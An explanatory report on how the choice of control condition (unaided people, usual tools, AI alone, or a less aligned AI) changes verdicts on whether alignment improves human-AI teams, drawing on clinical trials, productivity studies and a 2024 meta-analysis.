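# Choosing the control condition when testing whether alignment improves human-AI teams

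## What a control condition is, and how one result can yield opposite verdicts

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system working together to produce one result, such as a doctor and an image classifier making a diagnosis, or a student and a chatbot answering an exam question. Alignment, broadly, means changing an AI so that its goals, values or stated confidence fit those of the people it serves. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that earlier research on robots assumed an aligned AI would be a better teammate, an assumption that experiments need to test.

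To test whether alignment improves a human-AI team, experimenters compare the team's performance with a control condition, or baseline. Each condition in the experiment, including the control, is called an arm. There are at least four possible controls: people working unaided, people working with their usual tools, the AI working alone, and the same team with a less aligned AI. The same team score can be higher than some of these baselines and lower than others, so two researchers can reach opposite verdicts from the same measurements.

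### What the control stands for

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), control groups have one major purpose, which is to separate the effects of the treatment from the effects of other factors, such as the natural course of the disease or the patient's expectations. The control group shows what would have happened without the treatment being tested, and the guidance allows this to mean either no treatment or a different treatment known to work. A new painkiller could work better than no treatment in one trial and worse than aspirin in another. Both trials would be sound, but they would answer different questions because they used different controls.

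The choice of control also affects the size of the measured effect, usually in a predictable direction. *Comparative effectiveness research for the clinician researcher* points out that comparing a treatment with an inactive control is more likely to produce a large effect than comparing two active treatments. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, warns that giving the control group too low a dose of the older drug makes the new one look better than it is. An AI trial can weaken its control condition in a similar way, for instance by taking the search engine away from people who always have one.

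The control group can show what would have happened without the treatment only if its members resemble the people in the other arms. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start. If researchers instead gave the AI to volunteers and used everyone else as the control, the keenest users would all be in the AI arm. Drug trials also try to keep patients from knowing which treatment they got. An AI trial often can't do this, because people notice whether they have a chatbot, but it can when both arms use chatbots with the same interface.

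*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies these methods to AI. It defines a randomized controlled trial of AI as one that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on some outcome. In a benchmark, by contrast, researchers score the AI's own answers to a fixed set of questions, without human participants. The paper also lists hazards specific to AI trials, including contamination, which occurs when people in the control arm use the AI they were meant to do without. This makes the control arm more like the treated arm, so if the AI helps, the trial underestimates the benefit.

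The drug-trial categories fit AI experiments only roughly. Unaided people correspond to patients with no treatment, and people with their usual tools correspond to patients on an established drug. The less aligned AI is closest to a placebo, because ideally it matches the aligned AI in everything except the feature being tested. The AI working alone has no counterpart, because every arm of a drug trial includes patients.

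A control group's label can mislead. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the "No AI" control group could use Google with the AI features switched off, while the ChatGPT group had no search engine. Comparing ChatGPT with Google is reasonable, but a reader who saw only the label would assume the control group worked unaided. In what follows, "usual tools" means whatever people would use for the task if nobody offered them the AI under test, such as search engines, reference works, or perhaps an older AI.

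### What makes a team, and what makes an AI aligned

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in those experiments, a person made the final decision after getting input from the AI. That input can be a single recommendation with a confidence figure, or a conversation. Either way, the researchers score the final answer and treat that as the team's score.

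The meaning of "alignment" is much less settled. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* and listed six things an AI might be aligned with, including a person's literal instructions, intentions, preferences and values. They complained that researchers often use these words interchangeably. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that some papers in the field don't define the term, and that the definitions others give are often shallow. In experiments on teams, the word has three main uses.

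In robotics, alignment usually means shared goals or values. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), participants searched a simulated town for gunmen. Before each building, the AI recommended either going straight in or first sending in an armoured robot, which protects the searcher but takes about 15 seconds. How much an injury matters relative to lost time is a question of values, and the experiment had no correct answer to it. The AI scored each option as a weighted sum of injury and lost time. In the aligned arm, it estimated the participant's weights from their choices and adopted them. In one of the two less aligned arms, it assumed that the participant shared its weights. In the other, it estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict what the participant would do, but still scored the options with its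 own.

**Confidence a person can use.** Here the AI has no goals to speak of. It states a probability, and the person has to combine that with a hunch of their own. An AI is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. Calibration turns out not to be enough. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, call the two confidences perfectly aligned when the true chance of the event never falls as either of them rises. In symbols, if h is the person's confidence and b the AI's, then whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

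P(event | h, b) ≤ P(event | h′, b′).

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game to study alignment. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. Three groups had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, when the AI gave the same confidence for different piles, players tended to see fewer reds in the piles that held more of them. Their hunches were therefore misleading, and a sensible player who trusted red more when both their hunch and the AI favoured it would make worse guesses.

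Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to behave well with users, a stage called post-training. The common criteria are that the model should be helpful, honest and harmless. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) defines these as assisting with tasks as well as it can, giving truthful information without knowingly misleading people, and avoiding content that could do harm. The approach took shape in 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that learning from people's feedback made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.

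Developers worried from the start that this training might reduce a model's ability, and they called this loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a general set of tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the tax is negative if the score rises. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), small models scored much lower on many tests after the training, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher on tests that gave them no worked examples. These scores all come from the AI working alone, and a team's results can differ.

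### Six scores for one task

Suppose researchers run six arms on the same task and score each out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Arm | Score | Aligned team's lead over it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People unaided | 60 | +15 |
| People with their usual tools | 66 | +9 |
| People with the less aligned AI | 70 | +5 |
| People with the aligned AI | 75 | |
| Aligned AI alone | 80 | −5 |
| Less aligned AI alone | 82 | −7 |

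The team with the aligned AI scores 75 in every comparison. An office whose staff now work unaided would gain 15 points by adopting the aligned AI. If the staff already have a search engine and a shelf of manuals, the gain is 9 points. For a developer deciding whether the alignment step was worth its cost, the relevant gain is 5 points. A firm that could lawfully and safely hand the whole task to the aligned AI would lose 5 points by keeping people involved.

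The 15-point lead over unaided people has two parts, which the less aligned team lets one pull apart:

75 − 60 = (70 − 60) + (75 − 70), or 15 = 10 + 5.

Ten of the 15 points come from having any AI at all. The other five are the alignment effect, which is the team's result with the aligned AI minus its result with the less aligned AI. An experiment comparing only unaided people with the aligned team would find the 15-point gain but couldn't split it. It would find the same gain if the less aligned team had scored 60, in which case alignment produced all of it, or 78, in which case alignment did harm. Changing the human baseline doesn't help. Compared with people using their usual tools, the aligned team gains nine points, four from having an AI and five from alignment, so a tougher baseline shrinks the gain from having an AI but not the alignment effect.

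Alignment lowered the AI's solo score from 82 to 80, an alignment tax of 2, but raised the team's score from 70 to 75. A researcher who tested only the two AIs by themselves would conclude that alignment does slight damage and would miss that it helped the team.

In the same figures, the less aligned team scores 12 points below its own AI working alone, and the aligned team scores 5 below its own. The gap is 7 points smaller with alignment, but that overstates the team's improvement. The team scores only 5 points higher, and the other 2 points come from the aligned AI scoring lower alone than the less aligned one.

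Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, describe one way a less accurate AI can make a better team. In their model, a person accepts the AI's recommendation when the AI is confident enough and otherwise redoes the task. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1, redoing the task loses half a point, and the person never errs. Accepting is then worthwhile whenever the AI is at least 75% confident. Below that threshold, the AI's accuracy doesn't matter because the person ignores its recommendation. An AI can therefore improve the team's score by getting more answers right above the threshold, even if it loses so much accuracy below it that it is less accurate overall. On one artificial dataset, training the AI for the team in this way reduced its accuracy from 86% to about 69% but raised the team's expected score from 0.52 to above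 0.6. This shows little more than that such a gain is possible, because the people were simulated with a formula, and on a set of hospital records the simulated team's actual score fell from 0.80 to about 0.77.

The card game had real players, and all three groups used the same AI, so testing the AI alone would have shown no difference between the groups. But among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the better aligned groups ended on the right colour more often, by roughly 15 percentage points or more.

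Solo scores can also be a very poor guide to the size of the difference between teams. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 exam questions, and had people answer the same questions with each model's help. Working alone, the models were 25 percentage points apart on average. With users, the difference was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they had first tried the question themselves. These models differed in general ability, so the result isn't evidence about alignment, but it does suggest that one shouldn't infer a team's score from the model's benchmark score.

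### Augmentation, synergy and Hedges' g

Most verdicts in this literature are about augmentation or synergy. Augmentation means that the team does better than people without the AI. Synergy means that the team does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. Some researchers call synergy complementarity, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines equivalently as the team's expected loss being smaller than either partner's.

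The aligned team in the invented example shows augmentation (75 against 60) without synergy (75 against 80). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a real study with the same pattern, in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people sorting photographs of birds got 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy. On average, teams do better than unaided people but worse than the better partner alone, as in the hotel study. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found this again for generative AI.

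Neither word mentions alignment. A team can show augmentation, or even synergy, with an AI whose alignment training achieved nothing.

To pool experiments that score different things, such as accuracy, speed or essay quality, researchers convert each difference into Hedges' g. They take the team's mean minus the control's mean, divide by the standard deviation of the scores within the two arms, and shrink the result slightly, because small samples exaggerate it:

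g = (team mean − control mean) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)),

where N is the number of people in both arms together. Suppose scores in the example have a standard deviation of 15 points and each arm has 50 people. The 15-point lead over unaided people becomes g = 0.99, and the 5-point alignment effect becomes 0.33. By the usual convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The unit is the spread of the scores, so if the participants had been a more mixed group, with a standard deviation of 30, the same 5 points would come out at about 0.17. And a g means nothing until one knows which control went into it.

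### Four positions

As a rule of thumb for medical trials, *Should we reconsider the routine use of placebo controls in clinical research?* recommends a placebo when the trial mainly aims to explain how a treatment works, and suggests considering usual care when the aim is practical. Researchers who study human-AI teams disagree partly along the same line, and this report distinguishes four positions.

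One view is that the control should be unaided people, because the purpose of giving someone an AI is to improve on what they can do without it. A second is that it should be people with their usual tools, since hardly anyone works without tools and a new AI has to improve on the ones they already have. A third is that the team has to beat whichever partner does better alone, because otherwise there is no performance reason to form the team. A fourth is that a claim about alignment needs the same team with a less aligned AI as its control, because every other comparison mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of having an AI or a person.

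## The case for comparing with people as they work now, unaided or with their usual tools

A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a chatbot can either buy it or leave the doctors as they are. If law, professional ethics or liability requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital can't leave it to the chatbot, however well the chatbot scores by itself. The hospital needs to know whether its patients will get better diagnoses than they get today, and that requires comparing doctors who have the chatbot with doctors who work as they do now.

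Regulators often face the same question when they worry about people using an AI to do harm. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run "human uplift studies", experiments that measure how much access to an AI changes what people can do. The interviews covered 16 such studies, six of them mainly about biology or biological risk, and all but one randomly assigned people to have the AI or go without. A regulator who fears that a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen wants to know how much further the amateur would get with it than with a search engine and some textbooks, which anyone can already get.

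### Unaided people and people with their usual tools

"People as they work now" can mean people with no help at all or people with the tools they normally use. In the invented scores given earlier, unaided people got 60, people with their usual tools got 66, and the aligned team got 75. The team's lead over unaided people therefore splits into two parts:

75 − 60 = (66 − 60) + (75 − 66), or 15 = 6 + 9.

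People can gain the six points from search engines and manuals without the new AI, but the gain would look like the AI's effect in a trial with an unaided control, which measures the effect of having any help. Letting the control group use its usual tools measures what people gain by changing the help they already have.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran a trial with a nearly unaided control group. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss, with a report attached, and asked for a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. One group had an assistant built on GPT-4.1 in the same browser window. The control group had only the report, and the instructions told everyone not to consult outside sources or other people. Being offered the assistant raised scores by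 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. These large effects may not depend much on the control group's lack of tools, because the report contained everything needed for the answer and a search engine might have added little. The choice between an unaided control and one with the usual tools would matter much more on a task that depends on looking things up.

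Measuring people unaided can also help an employer find out whether staff are learning anything or only relying on the tool. After the task, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem and recall some details. People who had worked with the assistant did no worse than the control group, and the less educated among them did 0.17 standard deviations better.

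When the control group works with its usual tools, it also matters whether the AI group keeps those tools. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, the students who had ChatGPT lost their search engine, so the trial measured the effect of replacing search with ChatGPT. Most offices that buy a chatbot still let people use Google, so a better test for them would add the chatbot to the tools people already have. The clinical trials of doctors and medical students used this design.

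### Doctors, students and the public

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians in late 2023, giving them an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from marked every part of it.

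The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The researchers estimated the difference at 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) of −4 to 8. They had designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so the result doesn't rule out a modest gain, though it makes a large one unlikely.

Goh and colleagues also ran the cases through GPT-4 by itself three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%. They estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. This is slightly less than the gap between the medians because their estimate accounts for differences between cases and between people.

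GPT-4 made little or no difference to how well physicians did with their usual tools, but the physicians who had it scored well below GPT-4 alone. Someone who favours the usual-tools control can accept both findings and still hold that a hospital should act on the first. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had selected and summarized the cases, so GPT-4 did not have to interview patients or gather the facts, and its 92% score covers only part of the job. The trial is also dated, because developers have since replaced GPT-4 several times and physicians have had three more years to learn how to use a chatbot.

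GPT-4 helped physicians more when they were deciding what to do for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 physicians up to five cases with no single right answer. Expert panels drew up marking schemes that gave points for any reasonable answer. Physicians with GPT-4 and their usual resources scored 43.0%, against 35.7% for those with only their usual resources. The estimated gain was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who had it.

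I would be cautious about the size of that gain, for reasons that the researchers mostly give themselves.

 

The physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and a control group required to spend the same time might have closed part of the gap in scores. Graders also took no points off for wrong answers, so a longer answer could score higher just by including more material.

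The largest gain came from the least experienced people. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 medical students in Germany three written cases of diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Students who had GPT-4o as well as their usual resources put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students who had only the usual resources (Google and often Amboss, a medical study site). GPT-4o's own first suggestion was right 71.6% of the time, so the students who used it did only slightly better than the AI alone, with 79 right answers out of 102 compared with 73.

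The 45-point gap between the two groups of students overstates GPT-4o's effect. Students in the AI arm answered each case twice, first with their usual resources and again after consulting GPT-4o, while the control students answered once. On the first attempt, the AI arm's average confidence was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.06 higher than its accuracy. This implies that the AI arm got about 46% right before consulting GPT-4o, some 14 points more than the control arm. The same students then improved by about 31 points, and part of that may have come from reconsidering the cases.

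In one of the three cases, by contrast, the AI arm became less accurate after consulting GPT-4o. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, but GPT-4o usually suggested a childhood form of arthritis. The share of the AI arm with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% to 52.9%, slightly below the control arm's 55.9%.

Members of the public got less from chatbots than the students did. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of someone falling ill in everyday life. Participants chose a level of care, on a five-step scale from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they were considering. Three arms used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The researchers told the control arm to use whatever they would normally use at home,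 and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full descriptions, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users'. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and most people in every arm got it wrong.

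The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important facts. Across all the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about two thirds of the time or more, but users often failed to include it in their answers. The chatbot users might have done better than a control group forced to rely on memory, but no arm of the study tested this.

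These results vary so much that an average is little help in predicting the effect in any one workplace. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) reports a small mean gain for physicians (g = 0.20), while *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates from two studies that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Much of the variation may come from differences in how well people already do with their usual tools and how much of the case reaches the AI. The German students did badly without GPT-4o, and the researchers made them enter the whole case with a ready-made prompt. The American physicians did well without GPT-4, and the British members of the public often gave the chatbot only part of the relevant information. But the trials used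 different cases and marking, so this explanation is a guess.

### When the usual tools include AI

All of these trials asked a control group to work without a chatbot for an hour or less. Arranging this over days or weeks of real work has become much harder.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, still managed it. They work at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. They asked 16 experienced programmers to list real jobs that needed doing on software projects they knew well, 246 in all, and then decided at random for each job whether the programmer could use AI. Their measure was

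S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers predicted an S of −24%, and when it was all over they believed it had been −20%. In fact it was +19%, meaning that the jobs took longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large savings. People's impressions are evidently a poor substitute for a control arm, at least here. Even this control arm wasn't entirely free of AI, since the programmers could go on using search engines, some of which run on AI behind the scenes.

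In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. In the raw figures, jobs took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of problems with the no-AI arm.

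More programmers than before declined to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to decline. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

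Selective refusal of this kind hides the benefit of AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's jobs and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer submits only the jobs that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no effect. Randomization makes the two arms comparable only for the jobs submitted, and no statistical correction can recover the jobs left out. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved.

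Some programmers also abandoned tasks that had been randomly assigned to the no-AI arm, and one completed none of those tasks. METR considered this problem less severe, but it distorts the results in a different way, by making the two arms unlike each other. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI would be too short, and AI would again look less useful than it was.

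METR is considering several fixes, including shorter trials with better pay and a fixed set of tasks that programmers don't choose themselves. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would probably deter even more of the people who like AI best from taking part.

### Contamination

Cruces and colleagues tried to measure how many people in their control arm used AI anyway. Their software recorded when participants left the page and saved a copy of each answer every minute. In the control arm, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers found direct signs of AI use, such as pasted fragments of a chat, in 6% of the control arm, and suspicious jumps in answer length in another 7%. Of the people who had the assistant, 16% never used it for the task.

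Both things shrink the measured effect. If t is the share of the AI arm that uses AI, c is the share of the control arm that does, and using it raises a score by e on average, then

difference between the arms = (t − c) × e.

Here t is 0.84 and c is 0.13, so the measured effect is about 71% of the effect of using AI. Among the less educated participants, the gap in use was 70 percentage points. Their gain of 1.24 standard deviations from being offered the assistant therefore corresponds to a gain of about 1.8 from using it, if the people who broke the rules benefited as much as everyone else.

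Contamination moves the estimated effect towards zero whether the AI helps or harms. If Becker's programmers had secretly used AI on tasks where it was forbidden, the true slowdown would have been more than 19%, which is one reason the researchers asked for screen recordings. Cruces and colleagues say that contamination makes their estimate conservative, which is fair for a firm deciding whether to buy an assistant. In a biosecurity trial, however, an underestimate is dangerous because it makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

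Researchers can try to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, notes that participants may use public chatbots after hours and that search engines increasingly have AI built in. Some studies therefore restrict the control group to what the AI developer Anthropic called "2023 level online resources". The researchers who tested programming students also blocked the main chatbot sites, and they acknowledged that students don't normally use Google without AI features.

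A control arm like this is cleaner, but it no longer shows how people work now. It measures the gain over a worker from about 2023, which is useful for estimating the total effect of chatbots but much less useful for choosing this year's software. Paskov and colleagues list both shifting baselines and controls that don't represent the alternative relevant to the decision as threats to uplift studies. One remedy they discuss is for the field to agree on conventions for baselines.

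The other option is to let the control group use AI as it normally would. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers work for Microsoft, and both groups had Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The employees worked in pairs and had half an hour to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. The control pairs used Copilot however they liked. The other pairs had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through, and then have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

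The pairs given the prescribed method averaged 10.68 out of 22, against 15.63 for the control pairs. Twenty-six of the 97 pairs given the method handed in nothing, compared with four of the 97 control pairs. The size of the difference is doubtful. The AI that marked the documents favoured longer ones, and adjusting for length cuts the gap from 5 points to 3.3. All the control pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so tiredness may explain some of the gap, but it would have to be about three times as harmful as the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research to explain all of it. Many pairs also had trouble getting connected, so the low scores may be due as much to a clumsy procedure as to the method itself.

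This experiment has no group working without AI, so it can't show whether Copilot helps anyone. It tests whether a new way of using Copilot is better than the way staff already used it. In an office where everyone has a licence, this is a comparison with people as they work now.

A firm considering buying a better aligned assistant will often already use an older AI. The usual-tools control then starts to resemble a comparison with a less aligned AI. But the two assistants will probably differ in size, training data and much else, so the firm couldn't attribute any gain to alignment.

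### A human teammate as the control

An employer might also be choosing between an AI and another member of staff. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States either with another participant or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, much as a human partner could. Participants didn't learn which kind of partner they had until the end.

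People working with the AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker. Independent raters preferred their text but liked their images less. Ju and Aral ran a sample of the advertisements on the social network X, where they got about five million views. Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall.

The AI's advantage here is per worker. The published totals work out at nearly six advertisements for each person with an AI partner and nearly four for each person with a human partner. A pair of people therefore made nearly eight, more than one person and an AI made. An employer counting wages would find the AI ahead, but it comes out behind on the output of each team.

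The experiment also doesn't show that the AI was better than no partner because, as Ju and Aral point out, it had no arm in which people worked alone. Someone working alone might have made more than four advertisements, because they would have had nobody to consult, or might have made fewer. Both kinds of team could also use the image generator DALL-E 3, so even the human pairs had access to some AI.

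### What these controls leave out

The main objection to all these comparisons is that they can't separate the effect of alignment from the effect of having an AI, as the invented scores illustrated. In the management trial, for example, Goh and colleagues noticed that physicians with GPT-4 often took the patient's circumstances into account and wrote with apparent empathy. They suspected that some of this came from GPT-4's training on human feedback, in which people rate considerate answers highly, in effect suggesting that alignment training had improved the team. But their control physicians had Google and UpToDate, not a version of GPT-4 without that training. Such a version might have raised scores by less than 6.5 points, by the same amount, or by more.

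Defenders of the usual-tools control reply that a hospital buys a finished product, not alignment on its own, so it needs to know the combined effect of the model, its training, its interface and the habits of the doctors who will use it. A regulator deciding whether to allow the product needs the same figure. It is the developer's job to work out how much of the gain came from each part.

The trial by Bean and colleagues gives this reply some support. Suppose they had compared one of their chatbots only with a less aligned version of it, and found that people did better with the aligned one. They could truthfully have reported that alignment helped, but people trying to work out what was wrong with them might still have done better with a search engine. Without the usual-tools arm, the trial could not have shown this.

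That is a good reason to include people with their usual tools in any trial meant to guide a purchase or a regulation. But the total effect still isn't evidence about alignment. For example, a comparison with Google can't show that the German students' 77.5% was a success for alignment.

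## The case for comparing with the better partner working alone

In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 working alone scored well above the physicians who were using it. A hospital that compares only physicians with and without GPT-4 will miss that gap, because neither arm tests GPT-4 alone. Some researchers think the gap is too important to leave out, because if one partner would do the job better alone, putting the two together has made the work worse.

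Vaccaro and colleagues base the argument on what people expect from human-AI teams. Most people who talk about the potential of such teams assume that the team will do better than either partner could alone, since otherwise one would simply use whichever partner is better. In symbols, if the people, the AI and the team have average scores of H, A and T, synergy requires

T > max(H, A),

where max(H, A) is the larger of the two solo scores. A team that merely equals its AI has no advantage in performance, and it also uses up somebody's working day.

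They make exceptions to this standard, accepting augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI doesn't align with human values. They added the exception about values during peer review. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the paper, a reviewer comments that better performance may conflict with human values and ethics in some applications. The exception makes the choice of control depend partly on how well aligned the AI already is. A firm is unlikely to hand a whole task to an AI it distrusts, however well the AI scores, so the AI working alone is a realistic alternative only when it is aligned enough to do so.

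The terms "augmentation" and "synergy" also came from that review. The authors had called augmentation "weak synergy", but a reviewer pointed out that people get the same kind of benefit from Google or Word, which nobody would call synergy.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, arrive at a similar standard for a different reason. They argue that benchmarks in which an AI competes with people encourage developers to build replacements for people. They would rather test whether a team can do something that neither partner could do alone, or do a task significantly better than either could. They suggest a first trial that assigns real problems from open-source software projects to people alone, an AI alone, a team working together in real time, or a team working asynchronously. However, an employer could use much the same trial arms to look for jobs to automate.

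### From three arms to one number

In the invented example from earlier, the aligned team scored 5 points lower than the AI, its better partner. With the same standard deviation and group sizes as before, that difference gives a Hedges' g of −0.33, compared with 0.99 for the team's lead over unaided people.

Researchers pick the better partner by its average score over the whole task, not case by case. An AI that scores 80 may still miss some questions that most people get right, and a team can beat both partners only by exploiting such differences. If the people have the higher average, max(H, A) equals H, and the test for synergy is the same as the test for augmentation.

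A meta-analysis then pools the estimates from many experiments. A plain average would be misleading because one experiment can produce several estimates. Suppose researchers test four versions of an AI against one control group and score each for speed and accuracy. That gives eight estimates from overlapping sets of people, and treating them as eight separate experiments would exaggerate the evidence.

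Vaccaro and colleagues deal with this by using a three-level model, which one can write as

g(i, j) = μ + u(j) + v(i, j) + e(i, j),

where g(i, j) is the i-th estimate from experiment j. The average effect over all experiments is μ. The term u(j) is the amount by which the typical effect in experiment j differs from that average, v(i, j) is the further difference for one particular arm or measure within the experiment, and e(i, j) is sampling error. The model estimates how much each source contributes to the spread and gives more weight to the more precise estimates. The authors also adjust the standard errors for arms that share a control group.

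### The 2024 meta-analysis

The search covered work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and returned 5,126 papers. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the team. Only 74 papers met this and the other criteria. They contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes.

On average, the teams did worse than the better partner alone, a small but statistically significant loss (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The same teams in the same experiments did better than people alone, a medium to large gain (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74).

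The results also depended heavily on which partner was stronger:

| Team compared with | All 370 effect sizes | AI stronger alone (249) | People stronger alone (121) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |

Where the AI was stronger, the teams did 0.74 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.54 worse than the AI alone (interval −0.71 to −0.37). The AI's help therefore brought people a little over halfway from their own level to the AI's. Where people were stronger, teams with the weaker AI still did 0.46 better than people alone (interval 0.28 to 0.66). The 0.40 in the last column measures the same gain, and differs only because of how the statistical model shares information between the two groups of experiments. When the authors analysed the people-stronger experiments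 separately, both figures were 0.39.

Over all the experiments, the teams scored slightly higher than the AI alone, though the interval of −0.03 to 0.62 just includes zero. The teams did worse on average only when compared with whichever partner was stronger in each experiment, so it would be wrong to conclude that the AI does better without people.

The size of that loss also depends on which tasks and AIs the researchers studied. The AI was stronger in about two thirds of the comparisons. Weighting −0.54 and +0.46 by those shares gives −0.21, close to the published average. If the AI had been stronger in only half of them, the same calculation would give −0.04, almost no loss, even though no team had worked better. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that the configurations researchers study may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

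The meta-analysis proposes, but doesn't test, the hypothesis that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why teams gain when the person is stronger, since a person nearly always made the final decision.

The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, the teams did worse than the better partner (g = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text, the teams did better on average, but the gain was not statistically significant (g = 0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the results don't show that creation tasks generally produce synergy. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, compared with 336 from decision tasks.

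The authors think creating content suits teams because much of the work is routine. A person can supply the idea for a document while the AI fills in the standard passages. But in one of the experiments, summaries of online posts that an AI drafted and people edited averaged 5.5 out of 7, while summaries people wrote themselves averaged 5.8.

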